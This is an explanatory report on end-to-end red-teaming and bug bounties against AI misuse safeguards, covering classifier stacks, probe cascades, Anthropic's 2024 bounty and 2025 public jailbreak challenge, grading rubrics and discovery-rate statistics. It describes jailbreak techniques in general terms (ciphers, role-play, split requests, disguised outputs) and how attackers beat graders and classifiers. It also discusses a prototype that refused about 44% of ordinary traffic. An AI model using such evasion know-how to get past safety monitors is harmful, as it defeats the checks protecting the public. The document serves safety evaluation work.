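# End-to-End Red-Teaming and Bug Bounties on Deployed AI Misuse Safeguards

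## What a deployed safeguard system consists of and what counts as breaking it

Large language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer technical questions in chemistry, biology and computer security, and some of those answers could help a person make a weapon or break into a network. The companies therefore add misuse safeguards to their strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines these as technical interventions that developers use to keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. A live product's safeguard stack consists of all the layers between a user and harmful output, including the rules on who gets access, the model's own training, the software that screens prompts and answers, and the staff who review suspicious accounts.

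Companies and governments test a stack by asking people to attack it, which is called red-teaming. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. In an end-to-end test, testers attack the complete product as deployed, with every layer switched on.

### One request, layer by layer

When someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus, access rules determine which version of the product will handle the request before any model reads it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's current flagship model, describes separate programmes for vetted security researchers and life-science organisations. Their members can get help with some dual-use work (work with both peaceful and harmful uses) that the ordinary product doesn't provide, but the highest-risk kinds stay blocked for them too. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter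 model than everyone else.

Access rules depend on who the user is, and a company often does not know. A thief can take over a vetted account. Identifying users is harder still in the API, which other firms use to build a model into their own products. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a developer is seeking dangerous biological information or whether one of the developer's customers is doing so without the developer's knowledge. It introduced a field in which developers can pass on an identifier for each end user.

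The request now reaches the model, which refusal training has taught to decline or to answer only in general terms. The model reads the whole conversation, and it is the layer that most jailbreaks target. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured what each layer added by rerunning a sample of prompts that red-teamers had written against a guarded version of Claude. A helpful-only model, meaning one without refusal training, gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. (The figure is low because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions when rewording them to get past the safeguards.) Refusal training lowered it only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the prompts lowered it to 2%, and adding another on the answers lowered it to 0.5%.

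Newer models resist misuse better on their own. GPT-5's reasoning model responded safely to 92.1% of hard prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and Astra scores 0.998 out of 1 on severe biology requests in OpenAI's tests. The two test sets differ, so the scores don't show a trend.

A classifier is a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless rather than answering it. An input classifier reads only the prompt and can block a request before the main model starts writing. It can miss a request whose harmful content is split into innocent-looking pieces for the main model to put together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this class of attack "reconstruction".

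An output classifier reads only the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), Anthropic's version estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it halts the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can read the text as it appears, but the system cannot take back what they have already read. An output classifier can also miss a disguised harmful answer, such as one full of code words whose meaning only the prompt reveals. To address this, Anthropic developed the exchange classifier, which reads the growing answer together with its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found it clearly harder to beat than separate input and output classifiers, though it used about 50% more compute.

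Escalation is meant to reduce that computing overhead. In a later design by the same team, a first classifier read all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a second classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. Because a flag from the first classifier leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, the company can let it flag generously. The newest version replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple linear formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. Anthropic says the whole arrangement adds about 1% to the compute used.

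OpenAI's stack has a similar structure. A fast topical classifier determines whether a conversation concerns biology or another guarded subject. A reasoning model then assigns the response to a category in a threat taxonomy and blocks it if that category is forbidden. In OpenAI's reported tests of GPT-5, the topical classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones in a deliberately difficult set. Conversations that the topical classifier misses never reach the reasoning model, so only another layer could catch them. Astra has an additional safeguard for higher-risk uses. When its internal activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to resume.

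Monitors have more to check when a product browses the web and runs code, because harmful material can appear in the tools' traffic as well as in the answer. OpenAI noted that users of one such product, ChatGPT agent, might briefly see forbidden material in the running display of the agent's work even when the safeguards blocked the final answer. It judged that these fragments would rarely be detailed enough to do harm.

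The remaining layers act after the model has answered. Offline monitoring searches past conversations for signs of misuse. Account enforcement flags the users behind them, sends them to human reviewers and bans those who look dangerous. OpenAI also tries to recognise banned users who return under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. These layers can detect patterns that no single exchange shows, and OpenAI expects that anyone using its models to cause a biological disaster would need weeks or months of persistent probing, which leaves time to catch them. But they act too late to prevent a single damaging answer. They also struggle when a user divides work among sessions, accounts, products and tools so that every piece looks permissible, a danger the Astra card lists. In the API, OpenAI can block an end user's identifier, but it depends on the developer to stop the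 same person from signing up again.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works only on one request or a small group of requests. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and extracts highly detailed, specific harmful information, in effect turning the guarded model into an unguarded one. OpenAI's definition in the Astra card emphasizes reuse, requiring the attack to succeed across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Sharma and colleagues' definition is stricter about the answers, since an attack that draws a vague answer to every question would meet OpenAI's wording but not theirs.

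Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because of whom they expect to stop. The central fear is uplift, the amount that an AI system adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it, and above all the uplift of a non-expert to something like expert level. Sharma and colleagues set out what this would take. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert cannot tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one. They must cover nearly all the questions that come up along the way. And they must be detailed enough to act on. Someone with a narrow jailbreak gets past one obstacle and then has to invent a new attack for the next, with a fresh chance of drawing a ban each time. (The same paper turns this reasoning into a simple step-by-step risk model.)

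Extracting an answer is therefore not enough to count as a break, because many attacks make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that both scatter the request and disguise the output. Either jailbreak would poorly serve someone who cannot check the answers. But the gap between the two worried the researchers, who take it as a sign that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

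Anthropic's exercises account for this by grading answers against a rubric. A grading model counts how many of the expected pieces of information an answer contains and compares that count with the count for a helpful-only model's answer. The question usually counts as answered if the score is at least half the helpful-only model's. OpenAI likewise checks how much a jailbreak has degraded the model before rating the jailbreak's severity.

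The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is strong for novices and weaker for others. OpenAI's biological threat model also includes experts working with known agents, and an expert who is stuck at one step may need only a narrow jailbreak and can judge the answer. Checking is even easier in hacking, where an attacker can often run the code to see whether it works. The Astra card prioritizes broadly reusable attacks but also retains task-specific failures that enable a consequential step toward severe harm. Several narrow jailbreaks can also add up, so Sharma and colleagues pooled the results from all of each tester's reports.

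### What a test attacks

A model test attacks the main model with the other layers switched off. The jailbreak scores in the Astra card come from model tests, and the card states that they cover only one layer. A component test examines a single safeguard, for instance by running a classifier on labelled conversations and counting its mistakes. Only an end-to-end test shows whether an attack gets past every layer and whether the layers work together as intended.

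The verdicts can differ a good deal. Before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields to look for jailbreaks in the API. They reported 46 candidates. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a biological weapon, and that its monitor on the model's output would have blocked all three. So the campaign found real failures of the model and, by OpenAI's account, none of the stack. This is weaker evidence than if the monitor had blocked the attacks during testing, because the testers had worked with a prototype of the monitoring. Checking a finished attack afterward shows whether it gets through, but not whether its inventor could have adapted it.

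Even broad tests tend to leave out account enforcement. During the red-teaming of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of the testers' traffic through its enforcement process. Every active tester was queued for human review, and the reviewers banned them all. That is a good result for enforcement, but it also suggests that for the rest of the campaign the testers could fail as often as they liked without losing their accounts, which a real attacker can't do.

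### Who does the attacking

Four kinds of exercise recur. They differ in the people they attract and in what those people know.

| Exercise | Who takes part | What they may see | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Specialists chosen by a company or a government institute | Often more than a user sees, such as which layer blocked a prompt | For their time |
| Private bounty | Invited outsiders, for a limited period | A test system, sometimes with a description of its layers | For each successful attack, often by degree of success |
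| Public challenge | Anyone who signs up | What the organiser publishes | Prizes, if any |
| Standing bug bounty | Outsiders, with or without vetting, for as long as the scheme runs | The live product | For each accepted report |

OpenAI called its bounty for ChatGPT agent public, but admitted researchers only by invitation or application. It asked them to complete a "ladder" of several steps with one jailbreak strategy, which directly tests universality.

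What a red-teaming result shows depends on what the testers knew about the system and what they were paid for. Four private firms attacked Astra through a special testing interface that showed which stages of the stack had blocked an attempt. OpenAI says this let them probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would. Failure by testers with such help is stronger evidence for the safeguards than failure by outsiders, but their success leaves open how long an outsider would need. Sharma and colleagues point out that their bounty paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

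### Robustness and refusals

A system that refused every request would survive any red team, but it would also block every legitimate user. Anthropic's 2024 prototype had a milder form of this problem, refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. All classifiers involve this tradeoff, because each produces a score and someone has to choose the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as chemistry students.

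For the next version, Anthropic first set limits on false alarms and then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and the later system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Averages over all traffic can hide higher false-alarm rates on subjects related to weapons, because most conversations have nothing to do with them. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in false alarms more noticeable on chemistry questions. OpenAI says it accepts more false alarms in order to miss less misuse. On its difficult test set for GPT-5, about a third of the reasoning model's flags were wrong.

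In biology, OpenAI's system card for Astra shows a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra both answers harmful requests more safely and makes fewer needless refusals, which may be true across all subjects taken together.

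Access rules can ease the conflict by setting different limits for different users. Under Daybreak Blue, a configuration for authorised cyber defenders, Astra's completion rate on requests for proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of a software flaw) rises from 2.4% to 92%. One product may therefore contain several safeguard stacks, and a test of the strictest stack is poor evidence of how the loosest one performs.

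### Three questions for any exercise

Coverage therefore comes before any headline number. It consists of the harms the testers tried to cause, the products they tested, the routes of access they used and the settings they tested under. Attacker effort matters just as much, and it includes skill, computing power and inside information as well as hours. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Testers can prove that a particular stack has a universal jailbreak by finding one, but they cannot prove that it has none, however many attempts fail.

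## The first private bounty and the public challenge that followed

Anthropic first exposed its classifiers to a large group of outside attackers in 2024, in a private bounty that ran for two months and ended without a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it opened a related system to the public for a week, and a team of two found a universal jailbreak. Both exercises used test versions of Claude rather than the product customers used.

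### The private bounty

Anthropic announced the bounty on 8 August 2024 with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic already had an invite-only scheme for its public models (Anthropic, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*), but the new programme gave outsiders access to safeguards it had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), though the exercise that followed covered only CBRN.

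Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications. They asked applicants about their experience, along with some open-ended questions, and had Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. They invited 405 people, all but six of them through this process. Most had jailbroken models before and some were full-time bug hunters, though the group also included professors and newcomers. An estimated 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

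Participants tried to get the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by an input classifier and an output classifier, to answer ten CBRN questions. The team chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous in themselves, and described the system's architecture to participants. Participants filed reports through HackerOne, whose staff used Claude to grade each answer and told them which answers had passed. For most of the programme, participants could revise each report once after this feedback. When at least two answers passed, the team retrieved the original exchanges from its records and graded them again, so that nobody could win with invented text.

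Payment rose with the number of questions answered. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 in fees for a survey.

### How the team estimated 4,720 hours

The team's mean estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's abstract refers to the low end of that interval. Nobody had timed the participants, so the team worked from usage logs. It divided time into equal blocks and counted a participant as working for the whole of any block in which they sent at least one query. With half-hour blocks, a person who sent queries in six blocks would count for three hours.

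The right block length isn't obvious, because people also think and write between queries. The team therefore surveyed participants partway through, paying $50 per reply regardless of the hours reported, and chose the block length that best matched the 69 respondents' total hours.

To estimate the uncertainty, the team refitted the block length on 100,000 random resamples of those 69 replies. It then repeatedly fitted the method on some respondents and checked it on the others. The middle 90% of the resampled estimates was too narrow, and the team had to widen the range to the 0.05th to 99.95th percentiles for it to contain the right total 90% of the time. This suggests that the block method itself adds a good deal of error beyond what comes from having few replies. Automated querying matters less, since leaving out queries sent faster than a person plausibly could moved the estimate by less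 than 150 hours.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may overstate their own hours, in which case the whole interval is too high. Even if 4,720 hours is accurate, $95,000 for that time is about $20 an hour, which is modest pay for people recruited partly for their skill and weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could buy.

### Rubric grading, with a loaf of bread

The rubric used to decide each pass or fail is easiest to follow with a harmless question, such as how to bake a sourdough loaf. Sourdough rises with the help of a live culture called a starter.

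1. A helpful-only model answers the question five times.
2. A language model goes through each answer and lists the specific information in it, grouped by topic. One topic might be the oven temperature, with "230°C" and "450°F" both acceptable.
3. A language model merges the five lists into one rubric of topics that keep coming up. Suppose there are twelve: feeding the starter, telling when it is ready, flour, water, salt, resting, folding, the first rise, shaping, the second rise, cutting the crust, and oven temperature.
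4. The grader scores the five original answers against this rubric. A helpful-only answer typically covers about two-thirds of the topics, so suppose that the average is 8.4.
5. The pass mark is half the average, rounded up to a whole topic. Half of 8.4 is 4.2, so an answer needs five topics.
6. The grader puts the submitted answer into plain English if it is in code or another language, and counts the topics it covers. One matching phrase is enough to earn a topic.

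Suppose a participant asks only for a long, detailed guide to baking bread. Claude's answer covers flour, salt, shaping, cutting the crust and oven temperature. It scores five and passes, but it doesn't explain how to keep a starter alive, which sourdough requires.

In most of the best reports in the bounty, participants either reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent or drew out very long answers. Rewording got the question past the input classifier but also removed much of what made the answer dangerous, while long answers scored points because of their length. When Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found many that had the right key words without enough context for anyone to act on. In their later automated tests, they added a final step that the bounty had lacked, in which a language model decides whether the text answers the original question.

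### What the reports achieved

Participants filed 113 reports. None answered all ten questions at half the unguarded detail, although one briefly seemed to until the team traced it to a streaming error. Nine reports passed on more than six questions. At the stricter threshold, where an answer had to match the detail of a helpful-only answer, no report passed on more than five. The team also pooled all of each participant's reports, and even then the most successful person reached only six questions at full detail. (For the charts of these results it set aside 28 reports that were inapplicable, aimed at the wrong subject or replaced by a resubmission.)

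The null result is better supported at full detail than at half detail. The definition of a universal jailbreak requires success on the "vast majority" of queries, which would seem to allow a miss or two, but in the bounty Sharma and colleagues looked for ten out of ten. At half detail, nine reports had passed on at least seven questions, so the verdict depends partly on how strictly one counts. At full detail, strictness hardly matters, because five out of ten isn't a vast majority.

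Weak grading let through answers that were less useful than their scores implied, so there were probably fewer true successes than reported. But it also gave participants less reason to work on beating the classifiers, because they could earn money by beating the grader instead. Nobody knows how participants split the 4,720 hours between the two. Sharma and colleagues point out that none of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models while openly stating a harmful aim. This is fairly good evidence that the classifiers stopped attacks already in circulation, but weaker evidence about what participants might have invented if padded answers had earned nothing.

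The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate its developers call impractically high. The bounty showed that a very strict system could withstand this group of attackers for two months, but not whether a usable one could.

### A new system and a public test

Before publishing its results, the team trained new classifiers. Like the prototype, they learned from examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. This time the team spelled out the permitted topics, narrowed the forbidden subject to chemical weapons, and generated more training examples and disguised them in more ways. It built the new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the prototype's.

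In automated tests, these classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. No single disguising technique in the tests got answers to all ten target questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the system also resisted universal jailbreaks.

The public demo opened on 3 February 2025, the day the results came out. Anthropic described it as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new technique. Like the new classifiers, it dealt only with chemical weapons, so it probably ran those classifiers or close relatives of them. The new classifiers' refusal rate was less than half a percentage point above the unguarded model's. But Anthropic gave no refusal rate for the demo itself, so the large drop in refusals is an inference, although the change in subject matter is certain.

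Participants were supposed to use one jailbreak to pass eight levels, each with one question. An automated grader built on Claude checked whether each answer was detailed enough by comparing it with one from an unguarded model. On the first day, an interface bug let some users advance without jailbreaking anything, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

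Anthropic offered no cash at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported complaints that the company was crowdsourcing its security work from volunteers. On 5 February, Anthropic announced rewards of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. On 9 February, Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announced that someone had cleared every level but that a universal jailbreak "has yet to be found" (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, Anthropic said that one of the four successful entries was universal. It judged a second borderline because the participant had fed Claude parts of the answer on the last question and substantially altered the attack for some others. The other two winners had used several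 separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, which was $25,000 more than it had advertised.

The most successful attacks used codes, role-play, innocent substitutes for suspicious words, and instructions planted in the prompt. Participants in the private bounty had tried all of these kinds of attack. So the break required finding a version that worked, but not a new kind of attack.

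The grader made mistakes here too, mostly of the opposite sort. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected users ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the two who had passed level seven but not level eight. These refusals made the challenge slightly harder, so they can't explain the break.

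The figures usually quoted for the challenge are 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. They exclude everyone who failed to pass the first question, because Anthropic wanted to concentrate on people with some jailbreaking ability. In total, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 estimated hours. The filter is reasonable for describing the attackers, but it selects people by their success, so an estimate of how much effort the universal jailbreak took should mention both sets of figures.

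### Why the second system broke

| | Private bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 13,960, of whom 339 passed at least one question |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | Over 10,000 hours, about 3,700 of them by the 339 |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback on answers | Pass or fail for each question, usually with one retry | Automated grader that participants could run again |
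| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | No figure given |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The second system may have been no weaker than the first, since luck alone could roughly explain why the bounty produced no universal jailbreak and the challenge produced one. Suppose that both systems were equally hard and that participants found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average of one per 3,700 hours, as the 339 did in the challenge. The chance of finding none in the bounty's 4,720 hours would then be e^(−4720/3700), or about 28%. The chance rises to about 62% if the average is one per 10,000 hours, and drops to 8% if the borderline jailbreak counts as a second success among the 339. These estimates are rough, because one success is a poor basis for an average and some people get more done in an hour than others.

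Several real differences could also have contributed. The refusal rate is the most obvious, because a system that blocks nearly half of all harmless traffic is hard for an attacker to get past. The team had some evidence against this explanation. When it replayed a random tenth of the bounty's queries against improved classifiers that covered the bounty's own subject, fewer attacks succeeded even though the false-positive rate was only about 1.74%. But the people who wrote those queries had been trying to beat the old classifiers, and as Sharma and colleagues caution, a replay cannot show what they would have tried against the new ones.

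Feedback seems at least as important. In the bounty, participants could see when a classifier blocked them, but they had to file a report to find out whether an answer was good enough, and they usually got one more try. In the challenge, they could check an answer against the grader, adjust the attack and check again. Anthropic says this gave them a tighter feedback loop than a real attacker would have, since someone following dangerous instructions can test them only by carrying them out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and patch the weaknesses those users found. Both conditions helped the attackers, which makes the break less alarming than it would be in a live product.

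The task was easier too. If an attack had an independent 80% chance of success on each question, it would succeed on all ten questions about 11% of the time and on all eight about 17%. The narrower subject probably matters more than the shorter list, because a strategy that works on one question about chemical weapons is more likely to work on another than on a question about nuclear material. The bounty's questions varied in difficulty. At half detail, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

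An open competition also attracts people whom a selection process would miss. With nearly 14,000 people trying, a few exceptional attackers could decide the outcome even if the typical participant was much weaker than in the bounty. But the invited group had more experience on average, and most visitors to the demo didn't get past the first level.

The time limit was not the cause, because the exercise that produced the break had a much shorter one. Larger prizes might have helped a little. The winners succeeded after Anthropic had announced the prize money, but by then they had also had several days of practice, so the timing doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the practice.

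The refusal rate, the feedback, the testers and the subject probably all changed between the two exercises, and nobody tested the combinations needed to separate their effects. To isolate the effect of the refusal rate, for instance, Anthropic would have needed to give similar testers the same questions and grader on two systems that differed only in strictness. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes the company's next bounty, which went back to invited participants so that the company could respond promptly to submissions.

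The break showed that strong results in automated tests did not rule out a universal jailbreak. The system had blocked over 95% of machine-generated attacks, and no single technique had succeeded universally, yet people found a universal jailbreak within a week. This does not contradict Anthropic's claims for the classifiers, since the company had said at launch that they might not stop every universal jailbreak. In an interview quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, Mrinank Sharma, the paper's lead author, described the standard for judging them: "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?" The challenge gave a first rough estimate of that effort for a system that a company might actually deploy.

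### Should only universal jailbreaks count?

On the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison said he was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. On this view, a result of "no universal jailbreak" could sound reassuring even if the safeguards had failed many times.

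The paper Willison was discussing justifies its criterion in terms of uplift, arguing that a non-expert with only a narrow jailbreak would still be stuck at most steps of a long process.

Part of Willison's complaint is about the headline more than the exercise. The bounty paid for partial success, and Sharma and colleagues published how many questions each report had answered and how often each question was answered, so readers of the full paper can see the gaps he was worried about.

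The uplift argument is weaker for experts, and it also assumes that people don't share their methods. Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports but didn't pool reports across participants. Since four reports succeeded on even the hardest question, a group that shared its methods would have had passing answers to all ten questions at half detail. Many of those answers were probably padded or vague, so this overstates what the group could have done with them. But jailbreaks do circulate online, and counting only one person's successes leaves that out.

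The public challenge provides a clearer example, because two of the four winners got detailed answers to all eight questions by using several narrower jailbreaks instead of a universal one. On that fixed list of questions, they did as well as the winner with a universal jailbreak. That winner could simply ask a ninth question, while the other two might need a new jailbreak to get it answered. The reply therefore justifies treating narrow jailbreaks as harder to use, but not as harmless, especially when the attacker knows in advance what to ask.

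How much a partial failure matters also depends on which questions the model answers. Willison asked R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the first of the challenge's eight questions, which concerned safety precautions, and it answered confidently. Getting Claude to answer that question would therefore have given an attacker almost nothing new. An answer that an attacker needs to complete the process could matter a great deal, even if the safeguards blocked every other answer. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious actor would need answered, but they also deliberately avoided questions with dangerous answers, so their own ten could only approximate this. A count of seven out of ten on such a list is some evidence of how broadly an attack works, but very little evidence of how dangerous it is.

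Anthropic has kept universal jailbreaks as the main target. In its standing scheme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, it still asks for techniques that work regardless of the request.

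## Repeated bounties on four classifier systems

After the public challenge, Anthropic kept redesigning its classifiers and paying outsiders to attack them. Anthropic said in a February 2026 risk report that it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) compares four of the resulting systems.

The campaigns followed the pattern of the 2024 bounty, but participants now faced eight CBRN questions, and the maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. As before, an answer passed if it contained at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The paper calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight.

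### From two classifiers to a probe

The oldest design is Anthropic's reimplementation of the 2025 system, whose separate input and output classifiers could miss split-up requests and disguised answers.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then checks each new batch of the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that a split-up request often becomes detectable once Claude starts answering, because the reassembled text resembles the ciphers that the classifiers have learned to block.

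The team used no new training method to build the exchange classifier. It ran an ordinary input classifier on the answer as well as the prompt, which makes the comparison with the older design fairly direct. But the exchange classifier is based on Claude Haiku 3.5, while the older system's output classifier was a smaller model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a larger model to read the answers, rather than from showing it the prompt too.

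The two-stage cascade uses a small classifier to select which conversations go to a larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Part of that saving comes from the newer large classifier, which would have cut compute threefold by itself. Because the larger classifier doesn't check conversations the small one lets through, the team set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collections.

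In the newest design, which the paper calls "production-grade", a probe takes the small classifier's place. It multiplies each of Claude's activations, the internal numbers that Claude computes for every token, by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = W·ψ + b

Here ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for a constant. A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that computing z for a medium-sized, openly available model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

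Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. If two conversations share the same innocent opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% throughout the opening. To avoid this, the team weighted each token's training error in proportion to e^z, so tokens the probe already scores as harmful count most and harmless-looking openings count very little. It also averaged z over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd word from triggering a block.

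If the probe's score crosses a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's z plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On stored jailbreak attempts, this combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two making different mistakes, since the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

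### Discovery rates and discovery times

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Probe cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Discovery rate (per thousand queries) | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
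| Hours to discovery, as reported by the finders | 27 on average for the four that answered all eight questions | 100 for the one that answered all eight | 33 on average for all five | 30 for the only one |
| Classifier compute, relative to the oldest system | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The discovery rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries. Cunningham and colleagues chose it as their main measure because the campaigns differed in size, and red-teamers usually find more vulnerabilities in the same system during a longer campaign. By this measure, each redesign did at least as well as the system before it. The exchange classifier had less than half the separate classifiers' rate, and the probe cascade had a little over a quarter of the separate classifiers' rate.

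However, the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. Attackers sent the probe cascade 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, or about 114 an hour. People can't think up new attacks that fast, so many of these queries were probably automated or minor variations on earlier ones. A script can add thousands of queries to the denominator without getting any closer to a jailbreak, and an hour spent devising a single prompt adds only one.

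The team counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, because some people might have been using the free access for other purposes. This is sensible, but it makes the denominator of the discovery rate depend on the system under test. A stricter classifier moves more users above the 5% line, which adds their queries to the total and lowers the rate.

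Discovery times produce a different ranking. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the time to the quickest high-risk discovery, and the probe cascade ranks first on that measure at 30 hours. But the quickest time tends to fall as discoveries accumulate, and the probe cascade had only one. If discovery times in every campaign followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the quickest of five would take six hours on average and the quickest of 13 a little over two.

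By average time, the probe cascade is slightly behind the two-stage cascade and well behind the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's average must lie between 50 and 65 hours, because one of its two discoveries took 100 hours and the other must have taken less than 30 for the probe cascade to hold the record. Averages over one, two and five discoveries are too unstable to support any ranking, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the time measures depend heavily on how much testing each system received.

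The number of universal jailbreaks depends on the definition. A footnote in the paper describes a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. All 21 high-risk vulnerabilities arguably fit that description, including the one in the probe cascade, because each produced passing answers to at least six of eight questions. In its results, the team counts an attack as universal only if it answers all eight. By that standard, participants found four universal jailbreaks in the separate classifiers at half an unguarded model's level of detail, one in the exchange classifier and none in the probe cascade. For the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no attack answered all eight questions at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's, so one may have done so at half that detail.

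The savings in compute are much larger than the differences in robustness. The probe cascade needs 3.5% as much compute as the separate classifiers. Refusals fell less steadily, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. When Anthropic announced the new system, it described the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about 32% when measured from the reimplemented system's 0.073%. The rates also cover different periods. Most come from each system's first week in use, while the probe cascade's comes from a month-long trial on real traffic.

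The refusal rates strengthen the case for the exchange classifier. The team had set it and the separate classifiers to refuse the same share (0.1%) of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, the exchange classifier refused about half as much as the separate classifiers, so blocking more can't explain its lower discovery rate.

### The statistics of rare successes

Cunningham and colleagues give no margins of error for their discovery rates. The intervals and tests below were calculated for this report from the paper's counts, using the simplifying assumption that every query in a campaign has the same small, independent chance of producing a high-risk vulnerability.

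| System | Found | 95% interval for the rate per thousand queries | Chance of so few at the oldest system's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 | about 25% |
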